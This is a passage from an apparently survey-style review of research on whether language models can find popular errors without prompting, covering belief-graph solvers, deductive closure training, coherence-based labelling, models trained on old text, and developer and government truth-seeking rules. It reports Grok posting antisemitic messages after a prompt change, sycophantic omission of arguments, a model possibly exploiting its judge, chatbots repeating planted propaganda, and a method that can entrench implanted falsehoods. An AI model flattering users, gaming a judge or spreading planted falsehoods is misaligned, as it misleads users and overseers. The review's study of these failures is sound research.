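One approach gives the search for conflicts to a separate program. *BeliefBank* (2021) put a stream of true-or-false questions to a model and used a constraint solver to correct the answers, but it needed a ready-made list of constraints between them. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, had the model write its own. Their system handles a multiple-choice question in five steps:

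1. Turn each answer into a statement, such as "Heating ice will leave a puddle".
2. Ask the model for premises that would make the statement true, then for premises behind those premises, down to a fixed depth.
3. Ask the model whether it believes each statement and each inference, and record its confidence.
4. Add the negation of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two is true, and add rules that favour a single correct answer.
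5. Pass the resulting graph to a solver, which finds the cheapest way to make it consistent.

The solver minimises

$$\text{cost}=\sum_{s\ \text{changed}}c_s+\sum_{r\ \text{broken}}c_r$$

where $c_s$ is the model's confidence in its original verdict on statement $s$, and $c_r$ is its confidence in inference $r$. On the ice question, the model believed that heating ice melts it and that melting leaves a puddle, but denied that heating ice leaves a puddle. The cheapest repair was to drop the denial, which gave the right answer.

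Kassner and colleagues tested the system on three sets of questions, mostly about elementary science. To measure consistency, they took the inferences whose premises the model believed and calculated the share whose conclusions it also believed.

| Questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
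| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The gain in consistency is expected, since the solver optimises for it. Accuracy hardly changed, so the repairs must have spoiled about as many answers as they fixed.

In one example, the solver turned a right answer into a wrong one. The model correctly denied that river deltas could always provide fresh water, but it also firmly believed two false premises, that a delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. If its confidence was 0.6 in the denial and 0.9 in each premise and in the inference, dropping the denial would lose 0.6 and any other repair would lose 0.9, so the solver would drop the denial. Consistency alone doesn't determine which of several conflicting beliefs should be dropped, and the model is likely to hold a popular error with confidence.

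Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that the system got wrong. In about 30% of them, the solver failed to correct a false belief. In a similar share, which overlaps with the first, the graph lacked an important rule, such as that a person with two lungs can survive losing one. Missing rules are probably the greater danger with popular errors. If someone prompts a model to explain why heavy things fall faster, it will generate reasons in favour and won't produce Galileo's argument about stones tied together. The system partly guards against this by also prompting the model for reasons to believe the negation of each statement.

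Belief graphs do poorly on the four requirements. The questions have well-known answers that the model had very likely read, few of the mistakes are popular errors, and the solver rather than the model detects the mistakes. The method does show that a model's own stated beliefs sometimes contain enough information to overturn its answer.

### Training a model on what follows from its claims

A model doesn't automatically infer what follows from what it has learned. In one test, researchers trained a model on sentences that name a celebrity's mother, then asked who that mother's child was. The model answered correctly 2.2% of the time. The training text may therefore contain the premises of a refutation without the model putting them together.

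Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, tried to fix this by training a model on the consequences of its own claims, and raised the score on the same test to 48.3%. The method starts with a seed claim, which can come from the model itself. The model writes statements that the seed implies and statements that it contradicts, then estimates how likely each one is to be true. A program chooses the most probable set of verdicts that contains no contradiction:

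$$T^{*}=\arg\max_{T\ \text{consistent}}\ \prod_j P(t_j\mid r_j)$$

where $t_j$ is the verdict on statement $r_j$. The researchers then train the model on the outcome.

The program can reject a seed that the model rates as probably true. Suppose the model gives the seed a probability of 0.6, one of its implications 0.3 and a statement that contradicts the seed 0.8. If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradicting statement false, so the score is $0.6\times0.3\times0.2=0.036$. If the seed is false, the other two statements can both take their more probable values, so the score is $0.4\times0.7\times0.8=0.224$. The program rejects the seed because the second score is higher.

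But suppose the model learned the neighbouring statements from people who held the same misconception, and assigns a probability of 0.7 to the implication and 0.3 to the contradicting statement. Keeping the seed now scores $0.6\times0.7\times0.7=0.294$, and rejecting it scores $0.4\times0.7\times0.7=0.196$. The method can therefore correct a popular error only if the error has not affected the model's related beliefs. This is plausible for isolated trivia, but less so for a whole doctrine such as Aristotle's physics.

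Akyürek and colleagues applied the method to Llama-2-7B, using seed claims that the model had generated itself. Its accuracy at judging claims about well-known people and things rose from 71.7% to 83.5% without human labels. Training on the seed claims alone reached 80.0%, and training on all the generated statements without the consistency check reached 77.5%. The differences between these versions are not much larger than the variation between runs, so it is uncertain how much the logic contributed. The method did make the model more coherent. Before training, the model accepted both claims in 34.4% of pairs that can't both be true, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. After training, it accepted both in 19.2%.

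Akyürek and colleagues also proved that a simplified version of their method improves the answer to a question under certain conditions. Putting a correct seed answer in the prompt must, on average, multiply the model's chance of answering correctly by at least $1/p^*$, where $p^*$ is the lowest probability that a related seed answer is correct. If $p^*$ is 0.9, a rise of about 11% is enough. If it is 0.3, the chance must more than triple, which is impossible when it starts above 0.3 because no probability exceeds 1. The argument for expecting a high $p^*$ is that a model's most probable questions came up often in training, so the model is more likely to answer them correctly. That assumption fails for popular errors, and the researchers point to TruthfulQA as a possible exception.

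The same procedure spreads falsehoods just as well. In another experiment, Akyürek and colleagues gave the model ten false facts and asked questions whose answers depended on them. After ordinary training on the false facts, the model gave the answers they implied 0.7% of the time. When it was also trained on their consequences, it gave those answers up to 41.7% of the time. This is useful for updating a model when the facts change, but the researchers warn that a developer could also use it to make a false belief more coherent.

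### Labels that predict one another

Logical consistency alone can't separate truth from common belief. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second criterion, which they call mutual predictability. A set of true-or-false labels has high mutual predictability if a model that sees all but one of the labels can confidently predict the one left out. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for the labels with the highest score

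$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled claims})-\text{number of logical conflicts}$$

where $y_i$ is the label of claim $x_i$ and $\alpha$ is a weight, initially set to 50. Trying every combination would take far too long, so the search proceeds step by step:

1. Give a few claims, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the claims that already have labels.
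3. If two labels clash, for example because two different answers to one question both count as true, choose the consistent pair of labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$ by an amount $D$, keep it with probability $e^{-D/T}$, where $T$ falls from 10 towards 0.01 as the search goes on.

A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start of the search and almost no chance later. This lets the search recover from bad early guesses. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately. After the search, they trained the model on the resulting labels.

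The method did almost as well as training on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was right 90.9% of the time after training on its own labels and 92.0% after training on the correct ones. Contrast-consistent search, which relies on logic alone, scored 63.0%. On a test of whether solutions to mathematical problems were correct, the scores were 77.0% with the model's own labels and 78.1% with correct ones. Models can also do better than human labellers. The method was about 80% accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human judges.

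The TruthfulQA result bears on whether models represent truth or only what people commonly say. "True" and "commonly believed" would both label the answers consistently, so the search could have settled on either. Suppose the model predicts each of 1,000 labels with a probability of 0.90 when the labels follow the truth and 0.85 when they follow common belief. The log probabilities sum to −105 and −163, so the search would strongly favor the truth. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would favor common belief just as strongly. The search evidently settled on something close to the truth, which is decent evidence that Llama 3.1 can distinguish these misconceptions from the facts.

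Wen and colleagues' result doesn't show that Llama found the errors on its own. The benchmark's misconceptions all have published corrections, and its answers contain surface clues to which ones are correct. The researchers also couldn't search Llama's training text for those corrections.

Mutual predictability was designed for true-or-false questions, and *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* extends it to free text. The model first answers questions one at a time. It then answers each question again with all its other answers in the prompt, and repeats the process. According to the post, this amounts to sampling sets of answers in proportion to how well they predict one another. Models' mutual predictability scores correlate with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. But voters share popular errors, so this correlation is weak evidence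 that more coherent models make fewer of them.

### When the most coherent answer is wrong

Internal coherence maximisation finds whatever distinction a model recognises most easily. Wen and colleagues showed this with a deliberately impossible task, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. No model could have learned this arbitrary preference beforehand, and the method did no better than chance.

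A more worrying failure is that a method can pick up a distinction in the data that is easier to recognise than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on fact-checked political statements whose political leaning was unrelated to whether they were true. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt was about truth. One of the methods was a substitute for internal coherence maximisation that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work.

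Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the values. None of the methods handled all these challenges reliably, and combining several methods helped only partly. The model in the political test was small (8 billion parameters) and had to answer without reasoning, so a stronger one might do better. The researchers list human beliefs among the features that might stand out more than truth, but they didn't test widespread misconceptions.

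*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why these methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the joint probability that the original pre-trained model gives to the whole set. Choosing the most coherent set is then a form of regularisation, which means preferring simple explanations to avoid fitting noise. A set of answers is simple in this sense if it is easy to describe to someone who already has the pre-trained model. According to the theory, this kind of simplicity is a good guide because, of all available models, a pre-trained one comes closest to the process that produced the data.

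This explains why coherence removes random mistakes, which don't fit with the rest of a model's answers. But a model that closely approximates human writing gives high probability to the errors that people consistently make, so the most coherent set of answers may well include these popular errors.

### Inferring a fact that no document states

Galileo's argument needed only a few premises that appear together in Aristotle's physics. More often, the facts that refute an error are scattered across texts on unrelated subjects. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can combine scattered facts during training. They trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of short documents that gave the distance or direction between a known city and a place with a made-up name. For example, one document gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, but no document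 identified City 50337 as Paris.

Knowing a place's distance from one city narrows its location to a circle on the globe. Distances from two cities usually narrow it to two points, and a third distance shows which is right. The researchers used only cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances, so the model couldn't simply match them to memorised figures. They then questioned the trained model without including any of the training documents in the prompt or letting it reason in writing.

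The model named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over five hidden cities. When asked what people commonly eat there, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%. The food question required a further step, since no document mentioned food. When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt, the model essentially failed. It had apparently worked out the location during training, rather than reconstructing it from remembered distances when asked.

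Some other tasks were harder. In one, the researchers trained a model on the outputs of two unnamed arithmetic functions, mixed together, and asked it which functions they were. The model beat the baseline but was usually wrong. When the model had to combine two functions it had learned separately, it beat the baseline by 20 percentage points at adding or subtracting them, but by only 6 at applying one to the output of the other. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. Both models are now old, and a newer one might do considerably better.

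This experiment is the clearest evidence that a model can infer a conclusion its training text never states. The researchers invented the name City 50337, so no earlier text could have contained the answer. But no document claimed that City 50337 was somewhere else, so the model had to infer a missing fact, which is easier than overturning a claim that many documents repeat. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, thousands of documents did assert a falsehood, and models usually kept it despite what they knew. A direct question such as "What is City 50337?" is also a cue that there is something to work out.

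### Models that have read only old text

If a model's training text ends before anyone wrote the correction to a popular error, the error can be common in that text while the correction is absent. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to pretend it is, say, 1900 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on a question only indirectly. Several groups have therefore trained models on old text alone.

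The largest of these is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) reports that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, is a family of smaller models whose text ends in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946, according to daily.dev. The 1939 and 1946 versions could have read the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, but not an astronaut's denial of it. TypewriterLM's text also ends in 1913.

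It is hard to keep later knowledge out of a model's training text. Software converts scanned pages of old books into text, and talkie's developers avoided modern AI systems for this step because they can insert present-day facts. Later editors can also introduce newer knowledge. wal.sh's *presci-6L256d* describes a tiny model whose text is supposed to end in 1543, the year of Copernicus's book. Much medieval writing is available only in modern editions, and one page of a 1922 edition can contain a Latin verse from about 1220, a Middle English commentary and a modern editor's explanation. The model has never read a modern physics textbook but, according to wal.sh, it has "quite possibly read a Victorian scholar explaining one".

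*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with 2,344 historical events from between 1700 and 2025. One test measures how improbable each event's description is under a model. The improbability should rise after the model's cutoff, and it does for TypewriterLM and similar models, although the rise begins shortly before the cutoff. Another test uses questions about the events, and a correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. Neither test would necessarily catch a leaked correction that mentions no event after 1913, such as a modern footnote that says Aristotle was wrong about falling bodies.

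Post-training can also leak modern knowledge into a model. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* reports that the chat version of talkie learned to follow instructions with another language model as the judge. If the judge gives higher scores to answers that agree with modern knowledge, talkie can learn modern opinions without reading a modern text. Researchers looking for an uncorrected error should therefore test the version without post-training, although it is harder to question. They can also use a twin that the talkie team provides, which has the same design and amount of training but learned from modern text. If the twin rejects an old error that talkie repeats, the twin is probably recalling a correction.

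Of these models, GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on nineteenth-century text, comes closest to having rejected an error of its own period. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, its developer used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain. One example is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light were only a wave, brighter light should give each electron more energy, but the energy depends on the light's colour. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

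This result differs from finding a popular error in three ways. First, the prompt supplies the observation that conflicts with the old physics, so the model doesn't have to find the conflict in what it has read. Second, the model was rewarded in training for explaining why the old physics fails, which already favored answers that say it does. Third, the model's training data may have included some later knowledge. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard base model includes some text from after 1900, and the version that scored 0.58 seems to build on that model. The project has since trained a stricter version on text from before 1900 only.

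There is no well-documented case of talkie, Ranke-4B or TypewriterLM rejecting an error of its period without being led to it. Part of the problem is that all of them are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and a model that can barely follow a physical argument will not invent one. If they fail to notice an error, that is weak evidence of what a large model could do with the same text. But a large model needs more text than has survived from before 1900, let alone from before 1543.

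### Refuting a conjecture

Mathematics avoids the shortage of old text, because it has many open questions today. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved, and experts sometimes believe one for a long time before it turns out to be false. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler conjectured that no fifth power is the sum of four other fifth powers (using positive whole numbers). The conjecture stood until 1966, when Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published

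$$27^5+84^5+110^5+133^5=144^5$$

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Anyone can check this without trusting Lander and Parkin, or knowing how they found it.

When a model refutes a conjecture that was open at its knowledge cutoff, it can't have read a published refutation. The premises are also available, since they are textbook definitions and theorems. In both respects, mathematics provides a cleaner test than old books do.

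Checking is usually harder than in Euler's case, because most refutations are long arguments. Specialists can read the argument, or someone can translate it into a formal language that a proof assistant such as Lean checks step by step. The proof assistant guarantees that the steps prove the formal statement, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture. An announcement from the company that built the model is not enough unless someone outside the company has checked the argument or can repeat the check.

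Even when a model correctly refutes a conjecture, there are two reasons to doubt that it found a popular error. First, people who call a statement a conjecture are acknowledging that it might be false, and textbooks repeat that warning, whereas most people who say that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon don't add that they might be wrong. Second, the model usually knows that it is supposed to settle the question. If it generates a million candidates and a program tests each one, it may find a counterexample without ever having held a view about the conjecture.

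The request to "prove or disprove" a conjecture indicates that it may be false. A model finds the error much more independently if it is asked only to prove a false conjecture and replies that the statement is wrong, with a counterexample. To interpret such a reply, one would also need to know how often the same model claims to refute true statements.

### Searching for the missing correction

To show that a model found an error without having read the correction, researchers have to show that the correction was absent from its training text, whether the error comes from medieval physics or modern mathematics. The obvious method is to search that text. Finding the correction there seriously undermines a claim of originality, although it doesn't prove that the model used what it had read. If the search finds nothing, the claim is supported only to the extent that the search was likely to find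 the correction if it was there.

Bayes' rule shows how far. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before searching, that the text contains a correction, and let $r$ be the probability that the search would find one if it existed. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that there is a correction anyway is

$$\frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r)+(1-\pi)}$$

If $\pi$ is 0.5 and the search finds 90% of corrections, the remaining probability is about 9%. If the search finds only half, the remaining probability is 33%. Researchers can estimate $r$ by searching for other corrections that they know are in the text and counting how many they find.

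A search for exact words will often miss corrections, because the same idea can appear in another language, in different notation or under another name. For example, a model trained only on text written by 1543 could still have read an objection to Aristotle's rule about falling bodies, even though Galileo was not born until 1564. In the sixth century, the philosopher John Philoponus reported that two very unequal weights dropped from the same height land at nearly the same time. A search for Galileo's tied stones would not find this passage, and a model that had read it could reject Aristotle's rule by recalling it.

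The opposite mistake is to count the premises as a correction. The test only makes sense if the text contains the premises, and a thorough search will find many passages that come close to the refutation. The cutoff for a correction has to fall somewhere between a page that gives the stones' weights and a page that says Aristotle was wrong, and it is best to set it before seeing the model's answer.

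Outsiders can't search the training text of most leading models for a correction, because developers don't publish it. Wen and colleagues faced this problem with Llama. Training text could be easier to publish for models trained on old text, since much of it is out of copyright. The Zurich team plans to release the training data for Ranke-4B. The talkie team released its model in April 2026 without the training data, which Willison hoped they would publish later.

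It is easier to check that a correction was published after the model's knowledge cutoff than to check that the training data doesn't contain it, but a later publication date doesn't prove that the model never saw the correction. Mathematicians discuss results in talks, drafts and online forums before they publish them. A model with a search tool can also find the correction while answering, so a test has to switch such tools off or record what they return.

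### The requirement that no study meets

No study has yet shown a model pointing out, unprompted, a popular error that its training text leaves uncorrected. Existing designs can meet each requirement except the lack of prompting, at least in part. Old text can contain popular errors whose corrections came later, and open conjectures have no published refutation for a model to recall. The experiment with City 50337 shows that models can draw conclusions from premises scattered through their training text. But in all of these designs, something other than the model starts the search for a problem: a solver in the belief graphs, a reward for explaining contradictions in the case of GPT-1900, and usually the question itself in mathematics.

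Kimi K2.5 dismissed the implanted claim about a San Francisco earthquake, and Qwen3-8B flagged false claims early. Both responses were closer to unprompted, but both models had probably stored the correct versions of the claims.

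## How truth-seeking is defined, measured and observed in deployed assistants

Developers decide how a language model should treat disputed claims before they release it, and several publish those decisions. The US government has also written "truth-seeking" into its rules for buying models. These documents variously call for accurate answers, reliance on good sources, or independence from the consensus. A model can do all three on most questions, but not when a popular claim is false and the usual authorities repeat it.

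### What developers ask for

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, advertises its assistant Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", and its instructions have stressed independence from the consensus. In May 2025 xAI began to publish Grok's system prompts. The one for Grok's replies on the social network X told it to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In July a new line said that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. It is easy to check whether such a prompt makes a model disagree with newspapers more often, and much harder to check whether it disagrees in the right places.

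Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and relies more on values and judgement than on fixed rules. According to the constitution, Claude should "disagree with experts when it has good reason to", and its confidence should follow the evidence even where the evidence conflicts with official scientific or government positions.

Researchers can check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy by grouping its claims by confidence level. About 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true. Whether the model had good reason to disagree with an expert is a matter of judgement. The system card (a published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview scores the model's adherence to its constitution on 15 dimensions, according to a reader's notes that are also titled *Claude's Constitution*. Claude's assessment of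 the constitution is circular, as the notes point out and the system card acknowledges, because it relies on values that the constitution helped to instil.

OpenAI's Model Spec has a section called "Seek the truth together". *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the aim is to help users make their own best decisions without steering them towards an agenda. Under the rule on objectivity, the model should describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, so the rule favours deferring to such sources. Testers could check for this deference by changing which source makes a claim, as Schuster and colleagues did.

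Some of OpenAI's rules on truth are also optional. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Do not lie" as user-level rules. In the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), rules at that level are defaults that users or developers can override. A tester therefore has to know an assistant's instructions before deciding whether an untrue answer breaks the rules.

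### What the US government asks for

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The procurement memo that followed in December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), quotes both. Under the truth-seeking principle, models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

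Most of this principle requires accurate output. The part about uncertainty also assumes that someone can tell which information is reliable, and the principle doesn't require a model to doubt a claim on which reliable sources agree.

The memo sets no test of truth-seeking and no passing score. Agencies must request four things from a vendor:

- a policy on acceptable use;
- a model, system or data card;
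- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Depending on how it plans to use the model, an agency can also ask how training affected factual accuracy, which system prompt instructions cover contradictory information, and how the model scored on tests of bias, honesty and accuracy. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo doesn't bind national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies have begun to apply the memo. In a May acquisition letter, the Department of Energy (2026) says agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models.

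Enforcement therefore depends mainly on vendors' disclosures and users' complaints. Users can report only the falsehoods they recognise. If users and the agency believe a popular error and the vendor's benchmarks contain it, a model that repeats it will appear to comply, and users may complain about a model that contradicts it.

### When it pays to disagree

Asking a model to be independent of the consensus sounds closest to asking it to find popular errors, but the arithmetic is unforgiving. Suppose that the consensus is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions. Let $h$ be the share of consensus errors that a model rejects, and $f$ the share of consensus truths that it wrongly rejects. Compared with a model that always agrees, its accuracy changes by

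$$0.05h-0.95f$$

which is positive only if $h$ is more than 19 times $f$. A model that catches half of all popular errors would still do worse than one that always agrees if it also rejected more than 2.6% of popular truths.

A general instruction to be sceptical is likely to raise both $h$ and $f$, as Pradhan and Goley's request to look for flaws did. In their documents, neither the developers nor the US government asks testers to measure both rates.

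### Predictable changes of mind

A different approach is to examine how a model reasons, without deciding which answers are true. A rational reasoner can expect to change its mind, but it can't predict in which direction. Say it gives a claim a probability of 60% and is about to look for a piece of evidence that turns up 80% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. The chance of finding the evidence is $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.3=0.60$. By Bayes' rule, finding it raises the claim's probability to $0.48/0.60=80\%$, and failing to find it lowers the probability to $0.12/0.40=30\%$. On average the reasoner ends up at

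$$0.60\times0.80+0.40\times0.30=0.60$$

which is where it started. If it could foresee a rise, it should already have raised its estimate. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to measure belief entrenchment, the tendency to update towards whatever one already thinks. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the beginning and the end of a model's written reasoning and estimated how probable the model seemed to find the claim at each point. Over many questions, they then fitted the line

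$$b_{\text{end}}-b_{\text{start}}=M\,b_{\text{start}}+c$$

where $c$ is a constant and the slope $M$ is the Martingale score. A rational reasoner's score should be close to zero. A positive score means that the higher a claim starts, the more it tends to rise.

Here are two imaginary reasoners that start from the same four estimates:

| Start | End, entrenched reasoner | End, unpredictable reasoner |
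|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The entrenched reasoner always moves its estimates away from 0.5, and its score is 0.2. The unpredictable one changes its estimates by more on average, but its score is 0 because the starting estimate doesn't predict the direction of the change.

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, opinions from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, and predictions of whether a conference had accepted a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions.

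These scores are small, but their effect accumulates because they apply to each step of reasoning. If a model had a score of 0.1 and its updates averaged zero at 50%, a belief that started at 60% would reach about 66% after five steps and 76% after ten. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking hardly helped, with an average score of 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no prompt. In forecasting, when a model debated a copy of itself, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero, though these scores were also noisier.

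Entrenchment was associated with worse forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. With step-by-step reasoning, setups with a Martingale score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, while a Martingale score of 0.04 corresponded to forecasts that were worse than guessing. They couldn't show the same relationship for paper acceptances, perhaps because reviewers' decisions are noisy.

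A positive score can come from good reasoning as well as biased reasoning. Suppose a model cautiously starts at 70% on claims that are true 90% of the time, and at 30% on claims that are true 10% of the time. Good reasoning would raise most of the first estimates and lower most of the second, which gives a positive score. On the forecasting questions, the link between higher scores and worse forecasts counts against this explanation. No such check exists for the Reddit opinions, where the scores were highest.

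A model that never changes its mind also gets a perfect score of zero. A version of LatGPT that began and ended every chain of reasoning with the Pope's opinion would do so. The Martingale score can therefore reveal one way of failing to seek truth, but a perfect score doesn't show that a model seeks truth. He et al. also note that they measure the beliefs a model expresses, which may differ from what its activations represent.

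### Seven ways to fail

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* uses the Martingale score as one of several measures, each for a different failure.

| Failure | How the study measures it |
|---|---|
| Concealing conceptual confusion | A judge model, after a debate |
| Avoiding offence at the expense of accuracy | The same judge |
| Parroting common wisdom | The same judge |
| Confirmation bias | Martingale score |
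| Latent sycophancy | Whether reasoning omits points against the user's view |
| Inconsistent beliefs | Mutual predictability |
| Claims too vague to test | Whether an answer helps another model predict outside information |

The last measure failed because different predictor models disagreed about which answers were useful, and the results didn't correlate with users' ratings of the models. The other six showed some promise. On difficult conceptual questions, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.595 with a human's after calibration on three labelled examples, which is similar to the agreement between two panels of reviewers at a large AI conference. But a model trained to please this judge might learn to exploit it, and the study didn't establish that the correlation would hold after such training.

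The study uses "parroting common wisdom" for answers that apply familiar ideas where a new one is needed. Familiar ideas can be true, so the measure is not a count of false answers.

The sycophancy test bears more directly on how a model handles error. When a user supported, without giving a reason, a false answer that was easier to justify than the true one, models became less likely to mention considerations that were harder to think of but made more sense. The user's opinion seems to have changed which arguments the model worked through, which is worse than agreeing with the user to flatter them after reaching the right conclusion.

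Truth-seeking does not seem to be a single skill, because training a model to avoid one failure mostly didn't reduce the others. When models were trained on one measure and tested on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. Only two pairs of measures showed significant transfer. Training for consistency on conceptual questions reduced confusion, and training for accurate forecasts improved consistency. System prompts that made models better at forecasting also didn't make them better at predicting paper acceptances.

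Training on forecasts worked well within forecasting. The researchers rewarded a model for a good Brier score on events that had already been resolved. If an event's true probability is $p$ and the model reports $q$, its expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

which is lowest when $q=p$. For an event with a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and an overconfident 90% gives 0.25. The training made the model's probabilities more accurate and also improved its ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Ordinary training on examples improved the second by less and made the first worse.

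Unlike most training signals, this reward depends on what happened, however many people predicted something else. A model that absorbs a common misconception about elections will lose reward when the votes are counted. But the method needs questions with clear and fairly prompt outcomes, so it cannot correct a historical myth this way. Apart from the gain in consistency, the only benefit the researchers report on other measures is that the model became less likely to put avoiding offence ahead of accuracy.

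Another method rewarded a model for covering the considerations in human answers, without penalising it for adding others or reaching a different conclusion. The model became much better at thinking of relevant points, including on new subjects, though its judgement of those points didn't obviously improve. Combining this method with forecast training worked poorly, though it should have helped.

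The researchers describe the study as preliminary and warn against treating it as conclusive. The lack of transfer might be partly due to weak measures, since two imperfect measures of the same skill can disagree. Until someone rules that out, anyone who calls an assistant "truth-seeking" should specify which failures the developer tested for.

### Planted propaganda

Audits of deployed systems do a simpler test and check whether a system repeats a known falsehood. The think tank Demos took 50 narratives from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded by the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that Demos tested five models on these narratives in English, German and French. One narrative was that Ukraine processes the bodies of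 dead soldiers into meat products.

In 16.6% of responses, the model treated the organisation's material as a legitimate part of the debate, repeated it uncritically or endorsed it. A further 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. Another 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the organisation's articles as evidence for the story about human meat.

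These figures don't measure what most people would see in a chatbot. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 Mini was a retired model that had been available only to developers, and Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished product. The 30.9% group also combines different failings, because an answer can omit where a claim came from without endorsing the claim.

In April 2026, the company NewsGuard tested Mistral's free chatbot, Le Chat, on ten false claims about the war in Iran (Blachez, 2026, *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*). It used three prompts for each claim: a neutral question about it, a leading prompt based on the assumption that it was true, and a malign request for something like a news story that would spread it.

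| Type of prompt | False claim repeated, English | False claim repeated, French |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Malign | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Le Chat's headline rate of repeating falsehoods in English was 50%, a figure that gives each type of prompt equal weight. When a user simply asks about a claim, the rate is closer to 10%, though with only ten questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The malign prompts test whether the system will write propaganda on request, which matters for safety but reveals little about which claims it treats as true.

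Some of the failures show poor weighing of sources. Le Chat confirmed a false claim that the German chancellor had bought a "doomsday plane", citing a website registered one day before it published the story. On another false claim, about a typhus outbreak on a French aircraft carrier, it cited a site in the Pravda network, a group of hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material.

The network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year, most of which nobody reads, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Repetition bias makes this a sensible strategy, but it is less clear how well it has worked so far. When journalists at the German broadcaster NDR asked chatbots 30 questions, the answers cited the network only twice. Propaganda can also reach chatbots indirectly, for instance through Wikipedia pages that cite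 the network.

### The same question with different answers

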